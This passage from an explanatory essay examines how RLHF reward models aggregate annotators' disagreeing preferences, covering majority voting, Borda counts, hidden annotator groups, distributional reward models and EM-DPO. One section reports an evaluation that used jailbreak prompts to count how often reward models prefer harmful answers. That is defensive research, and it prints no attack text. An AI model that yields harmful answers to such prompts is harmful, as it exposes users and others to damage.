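The logistic loss works well in practice even though it breaks many rules of voting theory. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation. They prove that when each pair has only one label, as in most datasets, a response that beats all the others gets the highest reward. Under the same condition, if the recorded majorities form a consistent ranking of all the responses, the rewards reproduce it.

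The "majority" for each pair in this result is one person's vote, which considerably weakens the explanation. Suppose a different annotator judges each pair in the patient example. A wins both its comparisons 30% of the time, and B wins both its own 45% of the time. In the remaining 25%, the three labels form a cycle. The reward model is consistent with the recorded votes every time, but B is more likely than A to come first. A reward model also pools labels from many similar pairs, so the theorem's condition no longer holds.

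When a pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing them with the majority's choice before training. The loss then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of two-way votes they win. In the patient example, A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first. The 45% who would hate that answer no longer affect its reward, because training treats a 55% majority the same as a unanimous vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that many developers already reduce their labels to majority votes because they consider disagreement noise.

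A Condorcet winner may not exist. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that with just three annotators, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) concludes that reward-based methods are statistically fragile. But a cycle among poor responses does little damage if one good response beats them all.

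### Groups that pairs can't reveal

A developer who knew which groups the annotators belonged to could at least decide openly how to treat them. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise choices can't reveal such groups, which Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis proved in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025, first posted in May 2024). In their short proof, half the annotators have some set of preferences and the other half have exactly the opposite, so every pair splits evenly, as it would if every annotator were indifferent.

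Asking annotators to choose among three responses can distinguish these populations. Suppose three answers to the patient are increasingly frank. Half the annotators give them rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and the other half give them 4, 2 and 0. Every pair still splits 50-50. But when annotators pick the best of all three, they choose the middle answer 12% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent.

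Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved the general theorem earlier, in a 2012 econometrics paper on models of consumer choice. With unlimited annotators, one choice each from three or more options is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the responses vary enough in those features, and that annotators' preferences don't affect which responses they see. A neural reward model doesn't meet the first condition, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other rewards.

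Linking an annotator's answers can also help. In the example with three levels of frankness, an annotator who compares the middle answer with each of the others favours the same direction, franker or less frank, both times in 79% of cases, against 50% in an indifferent population. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the groups under mild conditions. Developers could link answers with little effort by keeping an anonymous identifier with each label.

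An even split may also occur without distinct groups, when annotators consider the two options equally good but the form doesn't let them record a tie. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences between people, unrecorded ties, or both.

### Comparing strength between people

Even if a developer identifies the groups, weighing their preferences against each other requires a common scale. If annotators always choose what they value more, multiplying one person's values by ten doesn't change that person's choices. So the choices can't show whether the directness group wants a blunt answer more strongly than the kindness group wants a gentle one.

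Counting votes equally doesn't require measuring how strongly annotators feel, but it still implies how much those feelings count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile in the annotators' individual rankings. Moving up one place therefore counts the same for everyone, whether the better response spares someone a slight annoyance or tells them how to pay for college. This usually gives extreme feelings less weight than averaging people's values would. That hurts the low-income students, but it also protects everyone else from a small group with fanatical views.

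Using stated strengths replaces this assumption with another. In the earlier HelpSteer2 example, the scaled loss let the 40% of annotators who called B "much better" outweigh the 60% who called A "slightly better", which is fair only if both groups mean the same thing by those words. Rescaling each person's answers doesn't settle the matter, because it can change which response wins. When the directness group cares mainly about style, A's average value is more than twice B's, but if the developer stretches each person's values to run from 0 to 1, B moves narrowly ahead, by 0.56 to 0.55. Gölz and colleagues' bounds rest on a similar assumption, that all users have the same range of values and the same $\eta$.

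People can also gain by exaggerating how strongly they prefer an answer, just as they can by exaggerating their willingness to pay. Pairwise votes reduce this incentive but don't remove it, because people can still misreport their order. Suppose the directness group learns that B is winning and starts claiming to prefer C, which gives no figure, over B. The Borda counts become 110 for A, 90 for B and 100 for C, so A wins. Only 36 of the 55 would need to do this for A to win. The false votes also teach the reward model that people like answers without figures, which could affect its rewards on other medical questions.

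### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of possible rewards in place of a single number. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the loss for a choice of $a$ over $b$ is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

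Another version, called categorical, spreads probability over a fixed set of reward levels. A wide spread suggests that people disagree about the response or judged it by different standards.

They tested the method on Anthropic's HH data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which standard each judgment used. The researchers then took jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. For the cautious scores, they used the 1st percentile of each response's range of rewards.

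| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range didn't help by itself, since the average score did worse than the standard model. The improvement came from the cautious score, which in effect rejects a response that violates any one standard. That is sensible for harmful requests, but on contested questions it would push the tuned model further towards answers nobody objects to. The method is also still limited by pairwise data. If annotators split evenly on every pair, equal means fit the choices perfectly whatever the standard deviations are, so the learned ranges depend on assumptions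 built into the model.

Chidambaram and colleagues keep the groups separate for longer. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with several copies of the language model, one for each group, and estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group. It then trains each copy with DPO, giving more weight to the annotators likely to be in its group, and repeats both steps. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this approach prominent among recent extensions of DPO.

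In one experiment, each simulated annotator had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made one choice. For each personality, the researchers took the copy that served it best and measured how often that copy ordered test pairs correctly.

| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
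| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with the true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three options improved results for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results were still far worse than they would be if the groups were known. In a second experiment, annotators simulated from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan made 32 choices each. EM-DPO was on average at most half a point more accurate than plain DPO, so separating the groups added little there.

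For a developer who can release only one model, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the copies to limit the worst group's regret. A group's regret is the reward it loses compared with having its own model. This method reduced the largest regret from 3.18 with plain DPO to 1.73 on the opinion data, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its regret, but rescaling them does, so the method still has to compare strength of preference between people.

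A developer who keeps several models must also decide which one answers. Choosing at random in proportion to each group's size would preserve the 55-45 split in the patient example, but patients who value kindness would get the blunt answer, their least favourite, more than half the time. Ordinary tuning on the pooled comparisons would give almost everyone the gentle answer. A model that first asked how much detail the patient wanted could give each group its favourite, but annotators can reward that question only if it is among the responses they compare.
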